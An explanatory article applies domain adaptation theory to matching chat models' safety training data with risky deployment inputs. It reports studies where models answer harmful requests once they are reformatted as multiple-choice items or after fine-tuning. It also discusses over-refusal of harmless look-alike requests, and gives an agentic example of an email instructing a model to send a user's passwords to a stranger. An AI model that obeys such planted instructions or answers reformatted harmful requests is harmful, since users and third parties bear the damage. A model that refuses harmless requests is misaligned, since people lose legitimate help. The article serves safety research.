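# Matching Safety Training Data to Deployment Inputs: What Domain Adaptation Theory Predicts

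## What does it mean to match safety data to deployment inputs?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could help someone do harm. Most of the training examples are plain questions followed by refusals. In deployment, risky requests also take other forms, such as quiz items, form fields or single steps of a longer task. Matching safety data to deployment inputs means changing the training examples to resemble the risky requests the model will receive. The idea draws on domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning about training on data from one setting to perform well in another.

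Suppose a chat model refuses when someone asks how to forge a prescription. A tutoring company then trains it further on multiple-choice questions to do well on quizzes. Later, a student types in a quiz item asking which of four methods of forging a prescription works best. This request is as harmful as the plain question, but it doesn't look like anything in the model's safety training, so the model may pick an option instead of refusing.

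Chat models do have this weakness. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 of them on safety questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. Baichuan2-13B answered every open-ended question safely, but in only 45% of the multiple-choice versions did it choose the safe option in every ordering of the choices. That strict scoring may explain some of the gap. Trouble with the multiple-choice format itself explains little of it, since the 14 models averaged 76% on multiple-choice science questions and 82% on open-ended ones. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals also weaken in newer models when a harmful request becomes a multiple-choice question, though far less in some models than in others.

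### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

The tutoring company's extra training is called fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller dataset. Each example pairs an input $x$ with a response $y$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make these responses more probable by minimising $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. Safety data are examples that pair a harmful or risky input with the response the developer wants, often a refusal. Adding them to the task dataset during fine-tuning is called safety mixing.

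The usual yardstick is attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. For a test set $H$, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge rates the model's response to } x \text{ unsafe}].$$

The judge is often another language model and sometimes a search for stock refusal phrases, so rates from different papers are only roughly comparable. The rate also depends on $H$, since a model can score close to zero on a test set of plain questions and still answer the harmful quiz item.

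Interest in safety mixing grew after Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. The share of responses with the worst harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing in 250 safety examples lowered the GPT-3.5 figure to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1%. A difference in format does not obviously explain the remaining harmfulness, because Alpaca and the added safety examples both consist of instructions and responses.

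How much fine-tuning reduces safety depends heavily on the data and the training settings. Guo and colleagues raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4% with only 100 Alpaca examples when they updated all the model's parameters. With LoRA, which confines the updates to a small set of added parameters, the rate after the same 100 examples was 2.4%. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that benign fine-tuning need not reduce safety. Gentler settings, such as a lower learning rate and larger batches, cut the attack success rate of a fine-tuned Llama 2 from about 16% to 5% without any safety data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA, the rate was zero. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate that both Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues had found damaging, which may partly explain why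 their effect was so large.

Researchers have not agreed on the mechanism either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists explanations ranging from safety training that affects only the first few words of a response to fine-tuning that pushes the parameters out of a "safe basin".

For the tutoring company, the most relevant evidence is fairly reassuring. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on seven task datasets, including multiple-choice questions and sentence completion. When the datasets were left in their ordinary form, the model answered none of the harmful instructions in a standard test set. Harmful answers became common only after the researchers reformatted the task data to train obedience, as a malicious customer might. So fine-tuning on ordinary quiz data need not make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.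 The harmful quiz item can still be a problem, because the original safety training may never have included anything like it.

### Four distributions

A distribution, in this setting, describes which inputs occur and how often. Discussions of matching easily run four of them together.

| Distribution | Typical input in the tutoring case | Who has samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety data | "How do I forge a prescription?" | The model's developer, who may not release them |
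| Benign fine-tuning data | A four-option question about photosynthesis | The tutoring company |
| All deployment traffic | Mostly homework, with some small talk | The tutoring company, after launch |
| Risky inputs within that traffic | A four-option question about forging prescriptions | Nobody before launch; later, whoever finds them in the logs |

Matched safety data aim at the last row. If $R$ is the set of risky inputs, the distribution that matters is deployment traffic restricted to $R$:

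$$p_T(x) = p_{\text{deploy}}(x \mid x \in R).$$

The restriction makes a large difference. Suppose the service handles a million requests a month and 200 of them are risky. A training set that mirrored all traffic would closely resemble deployment but contain almost no safety training, because only one example in 5,000 would be risky and the rest would teach the model to help with homework.

The benign fine-tuning data are not the target either, since they contain no harmful requests. Nobody has a sample of harmful quiz items before launch, but the company's dataset shows what a quiz item looks like. Matched safety data therefore combine the format and style of the fine-tuning data with the harmful content of the original safety data. Eiras and colleagues based their rewriting method on this principle, for a provider who can see a customer's dataset but not how the customer made it. This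 relies on a guess that risky requests will arrive in the same format as the task data. If the tutoring service also has an open chat box, some risky requests will arrive in other formats.

Papers on safe fine-tuning do not always aim at the last row. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the original safety data, the substitute safety data used when the originals are unavailable, and the task data. It measures lost safety on the original safety distribution, which is a sensible way to check whether fine-tuning has preserved earlier training. But if the original data had no harmful quiz items, a model could score perfectly on that measure and still fail on every such item.

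### Source, target and what changes between them

In domain adaptation, the source distribution is the one that supplies the training examples, and the target distribution is the one on which performance matters. For the tutoring company the source is a collection of plain harmful questions with refusals, and the target is the risky requests that students will send. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, write each as a joint distribution over inputs and correct outputs, which splits into two factors:

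$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x).$$

The factor $p(x)$ describes which inputs occur, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes the right output for each input. For a chat model, a right output is any response its developer would accept.

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ differs between source and target while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey about whether a city is overcrowded, taken on its main square. People who live in the centre are over-represented, but each person would give the same answer at home. The same shift occurs in safety data if nearly all of a developer's examples are open-ended questions, while a third of the risky requests in deployment are quiz items and the right response to each is still a refusal.

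Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same input calls for a different response. Kouw and Loog reserve the term for cases where the input distribution stays the same. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, require only that $p(y \mid x)$ changes. This looser definition suits chat models better, because a new deployment often changes both the inputs and some of the right answers. For example, a question about the highest safe dose of a sedative might call for a referral to a pharmacist in a homework app and a precise figure in a hospital's prescribing tool.

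Coverage is a separate condition, which holds when every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, or formally when $p_S(x) > 0$ wherever $p_T(x) > 0$. Few long prompts ever recur word for word, so in practice "kind" has to mean something coarser than an exact prompt, such as a format, a language or a category of harm. How coarse depends on a judgement about what the model will generalise across.

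Wang and colleagues showed what missing coverage can look like by fine-tuning two models on safe answers to open-ended questions until both answered all of them safely. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, one model improved only from 17% to 29% and the other fell from 11% to 7%. Safety data can also have gaps in the subjects it covers. Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning weakened refusals most consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. They suggested that the original safety data might have been uneven across categories, though they thought the pre-training text could equally be the cause.

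### When does the right answer stay the same?

Covariate shift is a fair assumption when one fixed policy applies to requests that differ only in presentation. If a developer wants the model to withhold instructions for making a nerve agent in every setting, refusal is the right response whether the request is a plain question, a quiz item, a translation task or a code comment. Some published policies have a fixed part like this. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI commits that customization of its own consumer products will never override principles above the "guideline" level.

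According to OpenAI, guidelines that developers and users can override make up most of its *Model Spec*. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. A hospital's instructions can therefore legitimately change the answer to the question about sedatives.

Whether this counts as concept shift depends on what $x$ includes. If the hospital's instructions are in the prompt and $x$ is the whole prompt, then the homework app and the prescribing tool send different inputs, each with its own right answer, and the covariate shift assumption still holds. The problem is then coverage, because safety data without operator instructions contain no inputs like the hospital's.

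Context that the model cannot see is harder to deal with. Let $c$ stand for a hidden fact, such as whether the person asking is a nurse or a child. Even if the policy for each combination of $x$ and $c$ never changes, the right answer given the visible text alone is an average over the people who send it:

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p_T(c \mid x).$$

When the model moves from a school to a hospital, $p_T(c \mid x)$ changes, so the best response to the same words changes. Kouw and Loog point out that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the target. For safety training, this means someone has to decide which responses are right in the new deployment, even if the training inputs match the deployment inputs exactly.

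A new format can also change the task unintentionally. Suppose a content moderation tool shows the model a threatening message and asks which of four rules the message breaks. The prompt contains harmful content, but the right response is to choose an option. If a developer reformats old safety examples to look like this and keeps the refusals as target responses, the model will learn to over-refuse, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

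### Reweighting, rewriting and generating

Developers can bring safety data closer to the target in three ways. They can reweight the existing examples, multiplying each one's training loss by an importance weight, $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so that examples typical of deployment count for more. They can rewrite an existing input, changing its format or style while keeping its harmful intent and the kind of response they want, as Eiras and colleagues did with fine-tuned chat models. They can also generate new inputs and responses from a description or a few samples of the deployment setting, as Wang and colleagues did to build multiple-choice safety questions for training.

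Reweighting cannot fill a gap in coverage, because a collection with no quiz items has none to give more weight to. Rewriting existing examples or generating new ones can add quiz items. Generating can also cover situations that no rewording of a chat question would produce, such as an AI agent finding a malicious instruction in a file it has opened. Both methods require more judgement than reweighting, because the developer has to guess what the new inputs will look like and check that each input's response is still right.

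## What do domain adaptation bounds guarantee when inputs change?

Developers match safety data to deployment inputs because they want fewer wrong responses in deployment. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known result linking the similarity of inputs to error. It gives an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new setting, such as when a spam filter trained on one group's email is given to a new user. The limit depends on the error in the old setting, the distance between the two sets of inputs, and whether any single model could do well on both.

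### The bound

The theory covers two-way decisions, so a chat model has to be simplified. Let $h(x)=1$ if the model refuses input $x$ and $h(x)=0$ if it answers, and let $f_S$ and $f_T$ give the right decisions in the source and the target. Both sets of inputs should include some harmless requests that look risky, because otherwise a model that refused everything would never be wrong. The source error is the share of source inputs on which the model decides wrongly, and the target error is the same share for target inputs:

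$$\varepsilon_S(h) = \Pr_{x\sim p_S}[h(x)\neq f_S(x)], \qquad \varepsilon_T(h) = \Pr_{x\sim p_T}[h(x)\neq f_T(x)].$$

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models that training could produce, such as every setting of a network's parameters. For every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S, p_T) + \lambda.$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any one model in the class can reach:

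$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\right].$$

The divergence term, $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ (read "H-delta-H"), compares the inputs by looking at disagreements between models. Writing $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ for the share of source inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ decide differently, and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ for the share of target inputs, it is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S,p_T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \left|\varepsilon_S(h,h') - \varepsilon_T(h,h')\right|.$$

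For example, if two models in the class disagree on 1% of plain questions but 40% of quiz items, half the divergence is at least 0.39.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also proved a simpler bound using total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. They preferred the H-delta-H version because nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because total variation counts differences between inputs that could never affect the errors of a model in the class.

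### Why the bound holds

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. Let $h^*$ be the model that achieves the joint error. If $h$ decides wrongly on a target input, then $h^*$ either decides wrongly too or disagrees with $h$, since there are only two possible decisions. Therefore

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*).$$

Both $h$ and $h^*$ belong to $\mathcal{H}$, so the definition of the divergence limits how much their rate of disagreement can change between source and target:

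$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S,p_T).$$

On the source, if the two models disagree then one of them must be wrong, which gives

$$\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*).$$

Substituting the last two lines into the first leaves $\varepsilon_S(h)$, half the divergence, and $\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, which is $\lambda$.

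The proof never assumes covariate shift. If no model can satisfy both the source and the target decisions, the conflict appears in $\lambda$.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

A developer can estimate the divergence from inputs alone, without knowing the right responses. The procedure is to take equal numbers of source and target inputs, label them 0 and 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier in the relevant class errs on a share $e$ of the inputs, half the divergence between the two samples is

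$$\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d = 1 - 2e.$$

The estimate is 0 for a classifier that can only guess ($e=0.5$) and 1 for a perfect classifier. The H-delta-H divergence uses the class of functions that mark where two models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree.

Finding the best classifier is usually computationally infeasible, so people train an ordinary one and use its error instead. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues did this with Amazon reviews, using a linear classifier to separate reviews of different types of product. They acknowledge that this gives a lower limit on the divergence, while the bound needs an upper one. Still, the more distant the source product was from clothing by this measure, the worse a sentiment classifier trained on it did on clothing reviews.

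For the tutoring company, the estimated divergence would be high. A classifier can separate plain questions from quiz items by looking for lettered options, so $e$ is close to zero. A language model can also recognise the format, so the class contains pairs of models that disagree only on quiz items. Half the divergence is then close to 1, which makes the bound useless because every error rate is at most 1. Rewriting the safety data as quiz items removes this difference in format.

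Checking before launch whether the rewriting has worked is harder because the company has no risky quiz items to compare with the rewritten safety data. If it used its ordinary quiz items instead, a classifier could tell the two sets apart by the harmful content in the safety data, even if the format matched perfectly.

### When rewriting damages the responses

Suppose a model's source error is 0.02, half the divergence is 0.15 and the joint error is 0.03. The target error is then at most 0.20. The developer rewrites the safety data, which reduces the divergence term from 0.15 to 0.05. If every response still suited its input, the bound would fall to 0.10. But the rewriting tool mistakenly turns some requests for help with forging prescriptions into questions about how pharmacists spot forgeries, and keeps the original refusals as the responses.

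| | Original data | Rewritten, responses still right | Rewritten, some responses damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Half the divergence | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joint error | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Limit on target error | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

In deployment, the model should answer the questions about spotting forgeries. If similar questions occur there, no model can match both the rewritten data and the correct deployment responses, so the joint error rises to 0.12. The limit is then 0.19, so nearly all the gain is lost. The source error stays low because the model learns the damaged refusals as easily as the good ones. The classifier test would also show an improvement, because it uses only the inputs.

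These figures are upper limits on the target error, so the model could have become worse even though the limit fell from 0.20 to 0.19. For example, the actual error could have been 0.04 before the rewriting and 0.15 after it.

### Discrepancy distance

Refusing and answering are not the only possibilities, and a developer may prefer to score responses for harmfulness on a scale. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to other losses. Their discrepancy distance replaces the rate of disagreement between two models with the average loss $L$ between their outputs:

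$$\mathrm{disc}_L(p_S,p_T) = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \left|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_S} L(h'(x),h(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T} L(h'(x),h(x))\right|.$$

If $L$ is 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement, this equals half the H-delta-H divergence. For harmfulness scores, $L$ could be the absolute difference between two scores.

They also proved a different bound. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best models in the class for the source and the target, and let $\varepsilon$ now stand for average loss. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

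$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + \varepsilon_S(h,h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}_L(p_S,p_T) + \varepsilon_S(h_S^*,h_T^*).$$

The bound from Mansour and colleagues can be much tighter than the earlier one, though neither is tighter in every case. Suppose the discrepancy is zero and the same model is best in both settings, with an error of 5% in each. If training finds this model, the Mansour bound is 5%, which is exactly right. The earlier bound is 15%, because it adds a joint error of 10% (5% from each setting) to the source error of 5%.

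Mansour and colleagues proposed reweighting the source examples to minimize the discrepancy, and showed that gaps in coverage limit how much reweighting can reduce it. Suppose a third of the target inputs are quiz items and the safety data contain none. Then no reweighting can bring the discrepancy below one third, provided that the class contains two models that disagree on every quiz item and agree on all other inputs.

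### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning algorithm can escape these limits in every case, even by using unlabelled deployment inputs. Learning from the source can succeed when the source and target inputs are close and the joint error is small. If either condition fails, then even under covariate shift, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there are problems on which the target error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

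Their example of close inputs with a large joint error uses 2,000 points in order along a line, numbered from 0. The odd points are the source and have label 0, and the even points are the target and have label 1. The class contains only threshold models, which assign 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two threshold models disagree on an interval, and any interval holds almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so half the divergence is only 0.001. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both distributions. Yet a model that assigns 0 everywhere makes no errors on the source and is wrong on every target point, and the joint error is 0.999.

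Suppose the even points had label 0 instead. An algorithm given labelled odd points and unlabelled even points would receive the same data in both cases. The target errors of any model it produces add up to 1 across the two cases, so the error is at least one half in one of them.

The same ambiguity arises when a good joint model exists but the inputs are far apart. Suppose a developer's safety data contain only plain questions. A model that refuses harmful requests in any format fits these data perfectly, and so does one that refuses harmful plain questions but answers every quiz item. Each would be right under some policy, and the developer can't tell which policy applies from unlabelled quiz items, however many there are.

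A developer usually knows the policy, though, and can write the missing labels. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on unlabelled deployment inputs alone. They do not count against matched safety data with carefully checked responses, because such data supply the target labels that the theorems assume are missing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that aligning inputs alone cannot create labels where the source has no information.

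Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also warn that reweighting source examples to resemble the target can increase the target error. They describe two problems with identical training data. Reweighting cuts the target error from 1 to almost 0 in one problem and raises it from 0 to almost 1 in the other.

The covariate shift assumption is also hard to check. When the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, as is especially true of prompts, the same input rarely appears in both source and target, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about source and target, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are easier to collect.

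### Making inputs alike can raise the target error

Many adaptation algorithms try to reduce the bound directly by learning an internal representation in which source and target inputs look the same, while keeping the source error low. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed how this can fail in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A model that assigns 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either, so the joint error is zero. An algorithm then shifts the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1, so both lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the divergence is zero. But source inputs now have label 1 in the upper half, and target inputs have it in the lower half. Every model is therefore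 wrong about each point in exactly one of the two settings, so the source and target errors always add up to 1, and a model with no source error gets every target input wrong.

The original bound still holds because the joint error has risen from 0 to 1. An algorithm that measured only the source error and the divergence would not have detected a problem.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for cases where the proportions of labels differ. Let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ be the right labels, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ the inputs after transformation. If the labels are at least as far apart as the transformed inputs, then for any model that uses those inputs,

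$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2.$$

The result also covers cases where source and target go through different transformations, such as rewriting safety data, which changes only the source inputs. Suppose every safety example ends in a refusal, but half of the risky-looking quiz items in deployment are legitimate pharmacology questions that the model should answer. If the rewritten inputs become indistinguishable from the deployment inputs, the lower bound on the combined error is about 0.16. The true minimum is 0.5, because a model that refuses all the safety examples must then refuse all the quiz items too. Adding harmless quiz items with ordinary answers would remove the mismatch in the proportion of refusals.

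The lower bound can be weak, and Zhao and colleagues point out that it is zero in their own shifting example. It is also easy to overstate. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), a follow-up, calls algorithms that align inputs "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ, on the ground that better alignment means a worse joint error. Better alignment raises only the minimum possible error, so the actual error need not rise if it was already above that minimum.

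Target error did rise in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and house numbers, using an alignment method called DANN on four source–target pairs. Target accuracy climbed in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The proportions of digits differed between the datasets, which fits the theory, but the experiments did not separate the effect of that difference from other effects of long training.

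Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound that replaces the joint error with the average difference between $f_S$ and $f_T$. That difference is zero under covariate shift, so they conclude that matching the inputs and keeping the source error low is then enough for a low target error. The odd and even points are a counterexample, because the inputs nearly match and the labels obey covariate shift, yet the target error is 1. The conclusion also requires the correct labelling to belong to the class of models used to compute the divergence.

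### How far a developer can rely on the bound

The bound gives a developer a reason to check responses as well as inputs after rewriting. Its numerical value is rarely useful. With finite samples, the version that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved has an extra term for the uncertainty in the estimated divergence:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}.$$

Here $m'$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the model class is. Their sentiment classifier was a linear model with a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each setting and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews from each setting. Large networks are far more flexible than this linear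 model.

The bound also sets the same limit for every model in the class with the same source error. For two chat models with the same architecture, this holds even if one has learned to recognise harmful intent in any format and the other has learned to recognise plain questions.

The bound limits average error, so it doesn't rule out rare but serious failures. If 2% of risky requests are about nerve agents, a model could answer all of them and still have a target error of only 2%. Mansour and colleagues did prove a limit on how much the loss on any single input can change when a model is trained on source data instead of target data. Their result applies to kernel methods such as support vector machines, and it assumes that the hypothesis class contains the correct target labelling.

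The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the joint error without target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would have little need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored the joint error in their experiments because a word of praise is positive in a review of almost any product. The right response to a risky request can vary more from one domain to another, as with the question about sedatives. After launch, a developer can label a sample of risky requests from the logs, but measuring the target error directly is then simpler than estimating the joint error.

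### Newer bounds for large models

Recent work has made the divergence term much tighter by measuring it for one trained model instead of a whole class. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) introduced a method that trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on unlabelled target inputs. The gap between these two disagreement rates replaces the half-divergence term in the bound. The guarantee assumes that this gap is at least as large as it would be if the true labels replaced the critic's predictions, which held in almost all of the paper's tests.

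When source and target overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree on similar inputs, which can make the bound too pessimistic. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reduced this problem by giving less weight to disagreement on target inputs that a classifier mistakes for source inputs. Its bounds were tighter and still reliable on several real datasets. However, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the training objectives in both methods can fail to find the most damaging critic, even with unlimited data, and a critic that is too weak makes the bound too low. The paper's replacement objective found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases tested, all in computer vision.

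None of this removes the joint error. Mishra and Liu include it in their general bound, but set it to zero in practice by assuming that the same labelling is correct in both settings. It is also unclear how well critics would work for chat models. A critic flexible enough to recognise quiz items could reverse its decision on every one, which would again put the limit close to 1.

A more flexible model class can contain a better joint model, which lowers the joint error, but it also contains more pairs of models that disagree, which raises the divergence. If the class contains every possible function, half the divergence equals the total variation. *Euclid's Gift* (2025) applies the 2010 bound to models that process images and text, and drops the joint error on the expectation that it will become negligible as models and training data grow. Making models larger also doesn't help with concept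 shift.

The same trade-off affects a bound for fine-tuned language models in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). The bound splits the gap between training and test error into uncertainty from a limited sample and a penalty proportional to the total variation between training and test data. The penalty is largest whenever the two share no examples, as with plain questions and quiz items, even if the model generalises easily from one to the other. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for analysing the errors of pre-trained models.

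Other work from 2026 obtains informative bounds for large models by keeping the input distribution fixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives such bounds for language models trained on tasks with checkable answers, with all prompts drawn from one distribution. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) limits how much any bounded measure of performance can change when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This procedure changes the outputs but not the inputs.

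*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) comes closest to safety testing. It covers models that grade other models' responses, and it gives informative guarantees even on a dataset of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. If the distribution of prompts changes, the guarantee no longer applies, and computing a new one requires a labelled sample from the new distribution.

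## When can existing safety examples be reweighted to stand in for deployment inputs?

Existing safety data often include a few examples that resemble deployment inputs. Importance weighting makes those examples count for more, so that weighted averages over the data match averages over deployment inputs. This can give a fair estimate of a model's error in deployment, as long as the examples cover every kind of deployment input and the weights are not too uneven. It helps less when training a very flexible model, because such a model can learn the right responses to several kinds of input at once.

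Suppose a developer has 1,000 safety examples. In 900, a user asks for something harmful in a chat. In the other 100, which are agentic, the model is using tools to carry out a task when it encounters something risky, such as an email with instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. In deployment, half of the risky inputs are chat requests and half are agentic. If the examples in each format are typical of deployment inputs in that format, the importance weight depends only on the format. It is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an agentic example and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a chat example.

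### The importance weighting identity

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the model's loss on input $x$ when the right response is $y$. The expected loss in the target is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(x,y)] &= \sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,p_T(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) \\
&= \sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) \\
&= \sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p_S(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)].
\end{aligned}$$

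The second line uses covariate shift to replace $p_T(y\mid x)$ with $p_S(y\mid x)$. The third line multiplies and divides by $p_S(x)$, which requires coverage to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) point out in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that the same identity holds for any function of $x$ and $y$ with a finite average, so it applies to error rates as well as training losses.

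Suppose the model responds wrongly to 1% of risky chat requests and 30% of risky agentic inputs. Its error on the developer's examples is 3.9%, because most of them are chat requests. Its error in deployment is 15.5%. The weighted average over the developer's examples recovers the deployment figure:

$$0.9 \times 0.56 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 30\% \approx 15.5\%.$$

To train on the weighted data, the developer minimises the loss $-\sum_i w(x_i)\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$, so an error on an agentic example adds nine times as much to the loss as the same error on a chat example.

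If the agentic examples include responses that the developer's current policy would reject, the covariate shift assumption fails and weighting gives those mistakes more influence. The coverage assumption fails if there are no agentic examples. Chat examples then have a weight of 0.5, and the weighted error of 0.5% omits every agentic error.

### Estimating the weights

The weights were easy to calculate here because only the format differed. For ordinary prompts, nobody knows $p_S(x)$ or $p_T(x)$. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) says that estimating each separately and dividing tends to work badly, especially when inputs have many features. Several methods instead estimate the ratio directly from samples of source and target inputs, without using any responses.

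One method reuses the classifier that estimates the divergence between source and target. Given equal numbers of inputs from each, let $c(x)$ be the classifier's estimated probability that $x$ came from the target. The weight is then the odds:

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

An agentic input in the example comes from the target with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6, which gives odds of 5.

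Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the average features of the source inputs match those of the target inputs. If $\phi(x)$ is a list of features, the method minimises

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} w_i\,\phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\phi(x'_j)\right\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ are the source inputs and $x'_j$ the target inputs. It also keeps each weight between zero and a chosen maximum, and the average weight close to 1. The kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs, and it allows the method to use a very long list of features without calculating them individually.

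Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a third method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). It builds $\hat w$ from bell-shaped functions centred on target inputs and chooses their heights to maximise $\sum_j \log \hat w(x'_j)$. The heights cannot be negative, and the weights must average 1 over the source inputs. A developer can tune KLIEP by computing the same sum on target inputs held out from the fitting. Kernel mean matching is harder to tune this way because it produces weights only for the source inputs it was given.

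All three methods give weights of about 5 and 0.56 in the example if format is the only feature they use. When they use full prompts, they can pick up differences that have nothing to do with safety. If every deployment prompt contains a product's name and no safety example does, a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, and every safety example gets a weight near zero. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a shift in an irrelevant feature can make the weighted loss more variable even when the weights are exactly right.

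They learn a shorter description of each input that keeps what predicts the right response, and calculate the weights from it. Across six datasets, this had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. For safety data, a simple version would be to weight only by format and category of harm. The guarantee requires the description to keep everything that determines the right response. A learned description may miss something that matters only in deployment, since *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) found that features from a network trained on unweighted data are biased towards the source data.

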